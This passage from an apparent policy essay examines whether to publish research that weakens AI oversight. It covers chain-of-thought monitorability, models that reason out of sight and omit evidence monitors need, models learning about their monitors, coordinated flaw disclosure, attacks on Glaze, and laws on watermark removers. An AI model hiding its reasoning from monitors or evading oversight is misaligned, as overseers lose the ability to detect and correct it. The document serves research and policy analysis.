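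In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported very different results. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and the new model, Astra, in 60.9 percent. These figures are not comparable with the 0.3 percent, because shorter texts are easier to control. Astra could also do much harder tasks without writing any reasoning. When it did write reasoning, it wrote less and often left out evidence that a monitor needed. Monitors that saw only its actions did better than they had with Sol, but monitors that also saw its reasoning generally did worse.

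OpenAI released Astra because in other tests it was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that some of those results came from reading Astra's chain of thought, which makes them less reliable for the same reason OpenAI was worried.

Just before the release, The Information reported that Astra was a looped model. Pachocki replied that Astra's depth of calculation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the position paper. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The LessWrong post questions this because monitorability fell further than past trends would suggest.

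In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) identified several reasons why models' reasoning can become harder to monitor, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Better basic training and some architectural changes help models reason without writing. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. On 2 December, the AI Security Institute reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its own tests.

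If OpenAI is right about Astra, withholding papers on looped models would have done little to protect its monitors, because ordinary progress was already weakening them. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it doesn't specify the limit in its system card.

### Would withholding a paper help?

One argument for publishing is that competitors will find the method anyway. Looped designs are already public, and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) cites one from 2019. According to the LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …*, The Information said that OpenAI's approach resembled the one behind Huginn, a small academic model from 2025. Korbak and colleagues had cited the Huginn paper as an example of research that could make reasoning unreadable. The paper may have given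 OpenAI a useful design, or OpenAI's engineers might have arrived at one without it. Shevlane and Dafoe also give weight to what people would discover without a publication, but not to the chance that another researcher will publish the same thing. The argument is weaker for an unpublished improvement that makes looping practical in the largest models, because few teams could discover it.

Safety researchers also need open models because outsiders see little of the reasoning in many closed ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI shows users only summaries, and that Google's programming interface returns a signed code in place of the text. Even Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, had to compare it with GPT-5.5 because Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

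Researchers have begun to use published designs to find out whether latent reasoning can be monitored. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's internal numbers correspond to meaningful steps, and that adjusting them can improve its answers. It tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, so its findings may not hold for the largest ones. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) proposes a model that explains its latent reasoning in words. People who studied Huginn could turn its intermediate states into words, though one of them cautioned that these were single tokens, not a coherent account. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing* suggests that such models could be easier to interpret, but its author put the chance that this was wrong at about 80 percent.

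Such studies don't require the most efficient version of a design. A team could release a small model for safety research and withhold the improvements that would make it commercially attractive. But safety researchers might then be studying something quite unlike what companies deploy.

The remaining argument for publishing is that deployment matters more than publication. A paper on latent reasoning doesn't weaken any monitor until someone trains a model to reason that way and deploys it. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and those companies can test how well their monitors work before release. If the monitors fail, a company can return to an earlier version of its model, whereas nobody can recall a published watermark remover. But this argument assumes that companies will give up a large saving when their competitors may not.

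### The pressure to adopt a cheaper method

Suppose five companies compete, and a new method saves each adopter 30 units of cost. Each adoption also costs each of the five companies 10 units, because incidents become harder to detect and investigate. Whatever the others do, a company is 20 units better off adopting the method than not. But if all five adopt it, each saves 30 units, loses 50 and ends up 20 units worse off than if none had.

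If only one company has the method and keeps it secret, the five together lose 20 units. If the company publishes the method and all five adopt it, they lose 100. Secrecy therefore limits the damage in this example, but only until the others discover the method themselves.

Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending its design. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. A company can also run a model it already has with more loops. Huginn's designers trained it with up to 32 loops and then ran it with 64.

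More loops may not help large models, however. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …* summarizes research in which two larger or later models, Ouro and Loopie, used only four and two loops respectively. An AI model wrote the summary, and the post's author had not read most of the papers, so it is weak evidence.

Secrecy can also put pressure on companies to give up readable reasoning. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". A competitor that wrongly believed OpenAI had given up readable reasoning might have done the same. Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, was more concerned about the reporting itself, and argued that only an extraordinary public interest justifies disclosing how leading companies train or run their models. But Achiam's reason was that disclosure spreads AI capabilities, and Achiam considers readable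 reasoning too fragile to rely on in the long run.

### Publishing the effect on monitoring

A company can keep a method secret and still disclose how the method affects monitoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recommends in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) that companies report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes. They could express it as a multiple of a known open-weight model's depth. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, possibly by interviewing staff without seeing the design. They would also review evidence about monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and each company would publish how it weighs performance against monitorability.

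Redwood also suggests comparing how much a method improves a model overall with how much it helps when the model can't write out its reasoning. Suppose past models that gained 10 points overall gained 6 without written reasoning. If a new architecture adds 10 points overall and 9 without written reasoning, the extra 3 points suggest that it lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down than ordinary progress would.

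Academic authors could report similar figures. A paper announcing that a design halves computing costs could also give the design's opaque serial depth and the share of planted misbehaviour that a monitor still catches. Developers choosing between two equally cheap designs could then pick the more readable one. If the less readable design is much cheaper, developers will still be tempted to use it, but the figures would show customers and regulators what the company gave up.

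No single figure is enough to show how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. Opaque serial depth measures how much reasoning a model could do out of sight, not how much it does. Visible reasoning may not help a monitor. In one case study in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a monitor with access to the correct answer did no better than always guessing the most common result. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore sets out five conditions for successful monitoring and asks developers to report on each. A contributor to *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is a nickname for latent reasoning) wants companies to commit to limits on architecture as well as to test scores, arguing that scores alone would make models look safer than they are.

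### When models learn about their monitors

Companies train models on text from the internet, which now includes many accounts of how they monitor chains of thought. A later model could learn from these accounts that someone is likely to read its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests this as a possible cause of Astra's decline, though nobody has shown that it was. The idea is plausible because telling Astra about a monitor could make it write disproportionately little in one of OpenAI's tests.

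Developers can filter such accounts out of their training data, and authors can help by adding a distinctive string of characters that the filters can detect. But copies and summaries often lack the string, some developers won't look for it, and a model that can search the web may find the research anyway. Thorough filtering could also make a model less useful for safety research.

Another remedy is to repair the damage afterwards. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one after training on artificial documents, and all three improved. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. But it puts direct pressure on the reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues warned could make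 the text less faithful. Someone adapting an open-weight model could also skip this step.

Keeping all research on monitors private would avoid the problem, but then outsiders couldn't check whether a company's monitors work. A company can instead publish how often its monitor fails and keep the monitor's exact instructions private.

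## Who should be told before publication?

Coordinated disclosure starts with warning whoever can fix the flaw. A developer whose program happens to defeat a watermark or detector may have to warn several companies, or may find that there is no one to contact.

### When there is no vendor

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and research groups, described how hard it can be to decide whom to warn while it was preparing advice on publishing AI research. Its example is a method for making realistic fake video. The weakness is in human eyesight, so no company can patch it. Researchers could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that. Checking such claims takes time and can lead to accusations of gatekeeping. Finding the right people is also hard without announcing that the method exists, and the announcement itself may be dangerous.

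When a method weakens several companies' models, the owners are easier to find, but a report to one may not reach the others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Researchers who had found such flaws several times asked Longpre, Zhu and colleagues where to report them, and the answer was often multiple places, each with its own form.

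Telling everyone also makes a secret harder to keep. Suppose each recipient has a 5 percent chance of leaking the warning before the embargo ends, independently of the others. With n recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 5 percent chance of leaking the method, the chance of at least one leak is 37 percent for nine detector teams and 87 percent for forty. A researcher can reduce the risk by sending the full method only to people who could use it to make repairs, and a short warning to the rest. If a detector has been abandoned, nobody needs the full method, but its users need the warning. If there are thousands of users, warning them is almost the same as publishing.

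### One report for everyone affected

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by some of the FLARE-AI researchers, had already called for better ways for outsiders to report AI flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) drew on it to recommend coordination centres that pass reports to everyone affected. Each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta might receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, while a government agency might choose reports about effects on cybersecurity. The paper also calls for a standard report template and rules for people who test AI systems.

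Subscriptions would make it easier to find the right people. A small team that maintains a deepfake detector could sign up for reports about that detector, even if researchers didn't know the team existed. But a tag for watermark failures would interest evaders as much as the people who repair watermarks. The centre would have to decide who may subscribe, so it would take over the vetting problem that Partnership on AI described.

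FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system presented in June 2026, implements part of this idea. Its makers surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The table compares FLARE-AI with six of the existing systems.

| System | Which AI systems it covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? | Process for sharing reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
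| Anthropic's security form | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bug programme | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's security form | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | Any | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

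The last column shows only whether a process exists, not how often anyone uses it. Eight of the 12 existing systems had such a process, including those of the three developers in the table. Even so, developers seemed to share little with each other.

A person who uses FLARE-AI first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs the person to the proper authorities and blocks an ordinary report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. The finished report identifies the affected system and describes the flaw and its possible harm. It is meant to give the recipient enough detail to reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. Developers told Longpre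 and colleagues that a model's name is not enough, because one model may have several versions and run inside other companies' products.

Someone who reports a flaw through FLARE-AI can just download the report, or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and flaw databases. If the report names a model, the system adds the relevant recipients to the list. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so attackers have one less place to look for unfixed flaws, though every recipient still has a copy.

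A report about a watermark also needs figures, which a report about an ordinary bug may not. An exploit for a browser flaw usually either works or doesn't, but a watermark fails at some rate, so a single text that the detector missed is weak evidence. In a trial of AI flaw reporting at the DEF CON hacker conference, participants had to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. The maker of a translation program could similarly state how many watermarked texts the program translated, how long they were and how many the detector still recognised.

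There is little evidence so far of how well FLARE-AI works in practice. Its makers asked security researchers to use it to report real flaws they had found earlier, then clarified confusing terms and added missing options such as "unknown". Several organisations have agreed to receive reports. But Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or developers to respond better.

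### What protects the person who reports?

A safe harbour protects researchers from legal action if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules. It is meant to remove the fear of prosecution that kept Niels Ferguson from publishing. Majumdar and colleagues want to extend such protection to people who test AI systems. US copyright rules already make limited exceptions for research on protected systems. FLARE-AI gives no legal protection. Its makers call safe harbours essential and acknowledge that a reporting system leaves difficult liability questions open.

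A company's promise not to take legal action binds only that company, so a researcher whose method affects nine companies' detectors would need nine promises, or a law that covers all of them. Someone who comes across a flaw while using a product can partly make up for the lack of a promise by reporting it anonymously. Anonymity is less useful to a developer who is about to release the program that causes the problem, because the release will show who sent the warning.

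Such a developer also has a commercial reason to keep quiet. Google owns a widely used watermark and also runs a translation service, so a small translation company that warned Google about its new program would be telling a competitor about an unreleased product. A coordination centre could describe the effect on the watermark to Google without naming the program, although Google might then find it harder to prepare a fix.

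### Can review catch the problem first?

Researchers can also ask for advice before they publish. Partnership on AI has proposed a pool of outside experts who would advise on difficult cases under confidentiality agreements. Its white paper makes six recommendations to individual researchers, heads of research, and conferences and journals. In related guidance, it suggests that researchers imagine looking back a year later and regretting that they published, then imagine regretting that they didn't.

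Researchers who wait to publish may lose credit for a discovery if someone else publishes it first. Under the guidance, they could post a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper, and later use it to prove that they had already written the paper. They could also ask a journal to accept the paper and delay publication until an agreed date.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the positive and negative social effects of their work. Partnership on AI questioned whether researchers are suited to this, since few are trained in risk assessment. It also asked whether publishing a list of possible misuses might inspire misuse, and whether authors should submit the list privately.

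The FLARE-AI paper includes such a discussion in its impact statement. It warns that a central collection of flaws could attract attackers, and explains that the system avoids this by not storing reports. It also says that small developers may struggle to connect to the system. Readers can use this information, but they can't tell whether writing the statement changed the design.

There is some evidence that a field's expectations affect whether researchers disclose flaws. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 security papers with 19 privacy papers. Security researchers who find a flaw are, in effect, obliged to notify those responsible. Privacy researchers seem to follow a different custom, and only 4 of the 19 privacy papers reported any such notice. The sample is small, and some authors may have warned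 companies without saying so in the paper. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a conference's rules from the habits of the field. Even so, reviewers can easily check whether an author has notified anyone, but they can rarely check a prediction about social effects.

### When a company reviews its own findings

Companies review research too, and their reasons for delaying a paper may have nothing to do with safety. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former employees told the Financial Times in a story published that April that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release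 of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company releasing its papers on the transformer today.

Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* recounts researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work showing Google's own models performing worse. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, reportedly to avoid seeming hostile. DeepMind replied that it follows responsible disclosure for security flaws, according to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*. That would explain delaying a paper while OpenAI repaired a flaw, but not withholding an unflattering comparison.

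Partnership on AI warned that a company might protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". A finding that a company's own watermark fails would be especially easy to hide this way. The company would have a good reason to wait, because evaders could use the result, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was staying silent for that reason or to avoid embarrassment.

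A fixed publication date would help them tell the difference. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model and described the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure, EFF, a US digital rights group, objected that security researchers who keep a flaw secret always intend to publish within a reasonable time, whereas OpenAI had given no date. A company could announce that it will publish a finding about its watermark in three months without revealing the finding. DeepMind's six-month wait has an end, but its reported purpose was to keep competitors from benefiting, not to give anyone time for a repair.

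Some staff may have left DeepMind because of the tighter rules. Fortune (2026) reported data from the research firm Zeki showing that, of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over the past year, 25 percent joined Anthropic and 21 percent joined Meta. Zeki's researchers suggest that the rules weakened one of the lab's main attractions for scientists. The timing fits that explanation, but competitors may also have offered better pay or more interesting projects. If the rules did contribute, a company that hides too much may lose some of the people best able to find its mistakes.

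### What Glaze's makers could do with a warning

A private warning can be useful even when no complete repair exists, as a dispute over Glaze in 2024 showed. Glaze, made at the University of Chicago, slightly alters a picture to make it harder for AI models to learn the artist's style. Like a watermark, it can't be updated in copies already in circulation, though it isn't an oversight mechanism.

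Four security researchers found they could undo much of the protection that Glaze and similar tools offered, and they told the tools' makers before publishing. The Glaze Project thanked them and confirmed in its own tests that the attack had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on the second. It then released version 2.1, with what it called short-term tweaks, and planned a stronger update.

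The team ran its first tests with its own reconstruction of the researchers' method and cited poor picture quality as one of the method's limits. The researchers then shared their code, which produced better pictures. Working only from a description, the team had apparently underestimated the problem. Schneier made a similar argument for publishing demonstration code in 2001, but here sharing the code privately was enough.

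The researchers and the Glaze Project disagreed about what to tell artists. The researchers worried that a weak tool would give artists a false sense of security, and that they might post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The update also didn't change the protection on pictures that artists had already posted. The Glaze Project took the researchers' concern to mean that imperfect protection was worse than none, and rejected that idea. It argued that spam filters and antivirus programs are valuable even though people keep finding ways around them. It thought most artists understood this and would update their tools and treat their pictures again. Its website already said that Glaze was "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry".

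Who was right depends partly on how artists respond to the tool. Suppose an artist would post 20 pictures without the tool, all of which imitators could learn from, and the tool fails for 30 percent of pictures. If the tool encourages her to post 60, imitators can learn from 18. If she posts 100, they can learn from 30. The tool therefore increases her exposure only if it leads her to post more than about 3.3 times as many pictures (1 ÷ 0.3). She may still consider that worthwhile if the extra pictures bring in customers. An accurate warning lets her make that choice, which is a reason to publish the finding even if nobody can fully repair the tool.

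Many artists evidently thought some protection was better than none. Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what’s next* reported that during the dispute, requests for the web version of Glaze were arriving faster than the team could approve them. But artists may have been responding to new threats from AI companies, and some had probably not heard about the weakness.

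In 2025 researchers from Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio announced LightShed, another method that defeats Glaze and a related tool, NightShade. They published a paper and publicised the weakness to artists, but shared the code only on request for research. By then people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge, so a private warning could not have reached most users. Restricting the code kept casual imitators from getting a finished tool, but it left the researchers to judge whether each request was genuine.

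### Who would notice an incidental defeat?

The researchers who found the weaknesses in Glaze had set out to test it. FLARE-AI also depends on someone noticing a problem. Its definition of a flaw covers anything that allows people to break an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety or security, which is probably broad enough to include a watermark that disappears when text is translated. But the translation program's developer has no reason to file a report, because the program works as intended.

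Partnership on AI's questions, which include what the worst and most surprising uses of a finding would be and who might want to misuse it, may not reveal the problem either. A team designing an image format could answer them carefully without thinking of deepfake detectors, because ordinary use can cause the damage, as Cannas and colleagues' tests of JPEG AI showed.

If developers release 50 new image tools in a year and people rely on 20 detectors, checking every combination would take 1,000 tests, whether the tool makers or the detectors' owners run them. But tool makers may not have access to the detectors, and the detectors' owners usually can't get the tools before release. Neither FLARE-AI nor the guidance from Partnership on AI makes either group responsible for running the tests.

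## What do laws and code hosts forbid?

Laws on tools with mixed uses rarely settle who should check for side effects, because most of them apply a purpose test, which judges a tool by what its maker designed or advertised it to do. An effect test judges a tool by what it does, whatever the maker intended. American courts had to choose between the two tests long before AI watermarks existed.

### The video recorder and the internet provider

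Universal and Disney sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy their programmes from television. An appeals court ruled against Sony, reasoning that copying was the recorder's main use and that virtually everything on television was under copyright. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a company isn't responsible for its customers' infringement merely because it sells copying equipment, if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

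The Betamax met this standard because people could record a programme to watch later. The Court considered that fair use, and many broadcasters had no objection. One educational station in Los Angeles published a guide to 107 programmes and allowed at least some home taping of 58 percent of them. The Court did not require most uses to be lawful or decide how many lawful uses would be enough.

In Sony v. Universal, the US Supreme Court worried about giving copyright owners control over a product they had not invented. Universal and Disney together supplied well under 10 percent of what was on television, yet a victory would have let them block video recorders, which people also used to record other companies' programmes. The owner of a watermark would gain similar power over translation software if it could ban any that damaged the watermark.

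The Court has since added a limit and then narrowed liability again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, whose file-sharing software had lawful uses, because the company had encouraged people to infringe. On 25 March 2026 it overturned a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that had kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Court held that Cox would have been liable only if it had induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, not merely because it knew about it. Two justices agreed with the result but objected to the majority ruling out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

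If knowledge alone made a company liable, the maker of a translation program would be legally safer not finding out whether the program damaged watermarks. The Cox rule avoids that problem, but it also protects a maker who learns of the damage and does nothing. These decisions apply to watermarks only by analogy, because removing an AI watermark usually doesn't infringe anyone's copyright.

### Design, other uses and marketing

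In 1998 Congress added section 1201 to US copyright law to protect digital locks, such as the encryption on DVDs. The section banned both breaking the locks and the tools for doing so. According to a court opinion republished by the law professor Seltzer, Congress feared digital copying would overwhelm ordinary enforcement and wanted to stop piracy before anyone made a copy. The court upheld an order against a hacker magazine that had posted a DVD-unlocking program alongside a news story about it.

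According to the statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, nobody may supply a tool that meets any one of these conditions:

- Its maker designed or produced it primarily to get around a lock.
- It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from getting around a lock.
- The supplier, or someone working with the supplier, knowingly markets it for getting around a lock.

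This is stricter than the Betamax rule, since a tool with many lawful uses can still be illegal because of how its maker advertises it. But if an unconnected blogger recommends an ordinary image editor for breaking locks, the editor's maker has not marketed it for that purpose.

Section 1201 also has a rule that favours makers whose products defeat a lock by accident. Companies don't have to design consumer electronics, telecommunications equipment or computers to respond to any particular lock, as long as the product isn't otherwise illegal under the three conditions.

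Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act probably doesn't cover AI watermarks. It protects measures that control access to a copyrighted work or restrict copying, and a watermark doesn't stop anyone from opening, reading or copying a file. Section 1202, which bars removing information about a work's author or owner, comes closer to covering them. But it applies only to people who remove the information intentionally and know, or have reason to know, that this will help or hide an infringement.

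### What security researchers may do

The statute allows people to break a lock to test a computer system's security, but only with permission from its owner or operator. One factor in deciding whether a tester qualifies is whether they shared the results directly with the system's developer. The factors for a similar exemption, for encryption research, include whether and when the researcher told the copyright owner, and whether the way they published the findings advanced knowledge or helped infringers. These factors give researchers a reason to practise something like coordinated disclosure.

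Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions. The current exemption for good-faith security research, in the Federal Register (2024), covers work on a lawfully acquired device, or on someone else's system with permission. Researchers must design their tests to avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly to improve security. They can still face charges under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

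A temporary exemption under section 1201 is a defence only for breaking a digital lock, not for supplying tools that break one. A researcher can therefore lawfully test a lock and still break the law by publishing the program that opened it. Security researchers made a similar distinction between describing a flaw and releasing code that exploits it.

In 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption to study biased, sexually explicit or infringing output from generative models. The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, recommended refusing it. She found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their online platforms, not from section 1201. The Librarian refused the exemption but agreed that Congress should look at research on AI security. A copyright exemption would also not help anyone test a company's hosted detector if the company refuses access.

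The exemption for security research is likely to continue. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it, and on 28 October 2026 the Register announced that she intended to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for medical device repair. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

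### China forbids malicious removal

China's rules apply directly to removal tools. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio and video. AI services must put a hidden label in a file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible label on the content. The government also encourages them to add watermarks. Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or to provide others with tools or services for doing so.

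The measures don't define "maliciously". A novelist who removes a label because it misrepresents how she wrote a chapter may not be acting maliciously, but it is unclear whether her tool would be legal if forgers also used it. Article 9 allows an AI service to leave out the visible label at a user's request if the user agreement explains the user's duties. The service must then keep records for at least six months.

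Chen Qiugu, a lawyer quoted by 尹, thinks advertising separates removal tools from ordinary photo editors, because a seller who promises to remove AI labels, evade detection or get past a platform's review shows malicious intent. Some sellers have responded by calling their tools retouching software, and one app with paid removal functions presented itself as a teleprompter, so regulators have to look at what a tool does as well as how its seller describes it.

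Article 13 leaves penalties to other laws. Chen says that sellers who knowingly keep helping customers commit fraud or fabricate evidence may, in serious cases, be committing a crime. On 30 April 2026 China's internet regulator began a four-month campaign whose targets included removal tools and tutorials. By late June the authorities had penalised some of the people behind them.

Nearly ten months after the ban took effect, *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (ocpl, 2026) described a thriving market in removal tools. Some AI services charged extra for output without a watermark, and platforms missed AI videos and wrongly flagged human creators.

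### The EU and California regulate the AI companies

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. This duty doesn't cover systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplies. Article 50 also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose any deepfakes they publish, even if the watermark has been removed.

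Providers are responsible for making marks hard to remove, according to a European Commission spokesperson quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report. Marks should withstand common edits and deliberate attacks, and the code of practice lists removal and regeneration among the threats that providers should assess.

Dmitri Roussinov of the University of Strathclyde told Business Insider that the AI Act doesn't expressly forbid third parties from removing watermarks. But if a remover uses AI to rewrite the text, its provider may have to mark the new version. A remover that complied would replace Claude's watermark with its own, which would defeat its purpose. Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University thought neither the Act nor Anthropic's terms appeared to ban making or sharing removers. Anthropic does forbid users from impersonating people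 by passing off Claude's output as human work.

The marking rules in California's AI Transparency Act apply to images, video and audio, but not text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the first duties began on 2 August 2026, for publicly accessible services with more than a million monthly users. The state had postponed them from 1 January to match the EU's timetable, according to the National Law Review. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in their output, offer users a visible one and give the public a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extremely hard to remove where technically feasible, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. The Act may be one reason large AI companies let anyone check pictures but not text.

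California's rules for licensees depend on the effect of a licensee's changes, whatever their purpose. The statutory text in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment* says that a provider licensing its AI system must require licensees to preserve the system's ability to add disclosures. If the provider learns that a licensee's changes have removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. A company that disabled an image generator's watermark while adapting it to draw hands better would therefore lose its licence, even if the change was accidental. With an open-weight model, however, revoking the licence doesn't delete anyone's copy.

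Mayer Brown (2025) reports that from 1 January 2027, hosting platforms must not knowingly offer a generative AI system that fails to add the required disclosures. According to LexBlog, these platforms are websites or apps from which Californians can download such a system's source code or model weights, which probably includes GitHub and Hugging Face. From the same date, large online platforms must not knowingly strip standard provenance data from what people upload.

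| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a removal tool | Must not supply it for malicious removal | No express ban, but AI-generated output may need a mark | No specific ban, but a large image, video or audio service must mark its output |
| Person who removes a mark | Must not do so maliciously | No express ban, but professional users must disclose deepfakes | No specific duty for ordinary users |
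| Host or platform | Social platforms must check uploads for labels, and app stores must check how AI apps label content | No duty under Article 50 to block removers | Code hosts must not knowingly offer generators that don't add disclosures |
| Does intent matter? | Yes, removal must be malicious | Not for the duty to mark | Not for licensees, but licensors and hosts must know of the failure |
| Applies from | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, and 1 January 2027 for hosts |

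All three sets of rules concern labels on content, and none forbids a company from weakening a monitor that reads an AI model's reasoning.

### GitHub's rules on dangerous code

In March 2021 the Vietnamese security researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on GitHub that exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had released patches about a week earlier, but attackers were breaking into many unpatched servers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours because of these attacks.

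Some researchers suspected that GitHub was protecting its owner, since it hosted plenty of exploits for other companies' products. Others thought it was reckless to publish working code while so many servers were exposed, and research on earlier exploits gives this view some support. The dispute was hard to settle because GitHub's rules did not clearly separate security research from malicious code.

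After consulting its users, GitHub adopted a policy in June 2021 that expressly allowed dual-use security code, meaning code that helps both defenders and attackers. GitHub would assume that people who posted such code had good intentions, but it could restrict a project if attackers were using the platform to deliver an exploit or malware in an ongoing campaign. It would normally require people to log in to see the code, and would remove the code only as a last resort. Owners could appeal. The decision thus depended on current harm as well as the code's purpose, and GitHub could lift a restriction once the attack ended.

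In 2024 GitHub added a rule against synthetic media projects designed or promoted for making sexual images without consent or for disinformation. A general image generator can stay on the site even if some people misuse it in these ways, but the same code may break the rule if its description encourages that misuse.

Neither rule clearly covers a watermark remover, which doesn't attack a computer or create a fake image. Guillaume Meyer's remover was still on GitHub nine days after Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, according to Stanciuc. In China, Chen argued that the online marketplaces where people sell such tools should check listings and take them down.

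### Three tools under the same tests

The tests give different results for a program built to remove watermarks, a rewriting tool whose maker advertises that it evades detection, and a program that restores damaged photographs and happens to weaken watermarks. In the table, the first two are text tools. The entries for the conditions on design, other uses and marketing apply section 1201 as if it also protected watermarks and detectors.

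| | Dedicated remover | Rewriting tool advertised as evading detection | Image restorer with an unadvertised side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial lawful uses? | Arguably, such as removing a misleading mark | Yes | Yes |
| Designed primarily for defeat? | Yes | Depends on how the maker developed it | No |
| Little other use? | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Marketed for defeat? | Yes | Yes | No |
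| China's Article 10 | Probably illegal | Probably illegal if it removes labels | Probably legal |
| EU's Article 50 | No express ban, but may need to mark its output | No express ban, but may need to mark its output | No express ban, and may be exempt from marking |
| Effect test alone | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

The maker's motive matters less than the tool's function. Meyer's program would fail the design condition because he designed it to remove watermarks, whatever his reasons for objecting to them. The Betamax rule might protect it, since removing a misleading mark from one's own writing is a lawful use, so that rule would be a weak way to control watermark removers.

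The rewriting tool is easiest to judge by its marketing, but the company could delete one sentence from its website and sell the same program as a writing assistant. Regulators could still examine how the company developed it. If engineers kept adjusting the program until detectors stopped flagging its output, that would be evidence that they designed it to evade detection. China's ban may not cover every such tool, because Article 10 protects labels and a program might disguise only the statistical traces that detectors look for.

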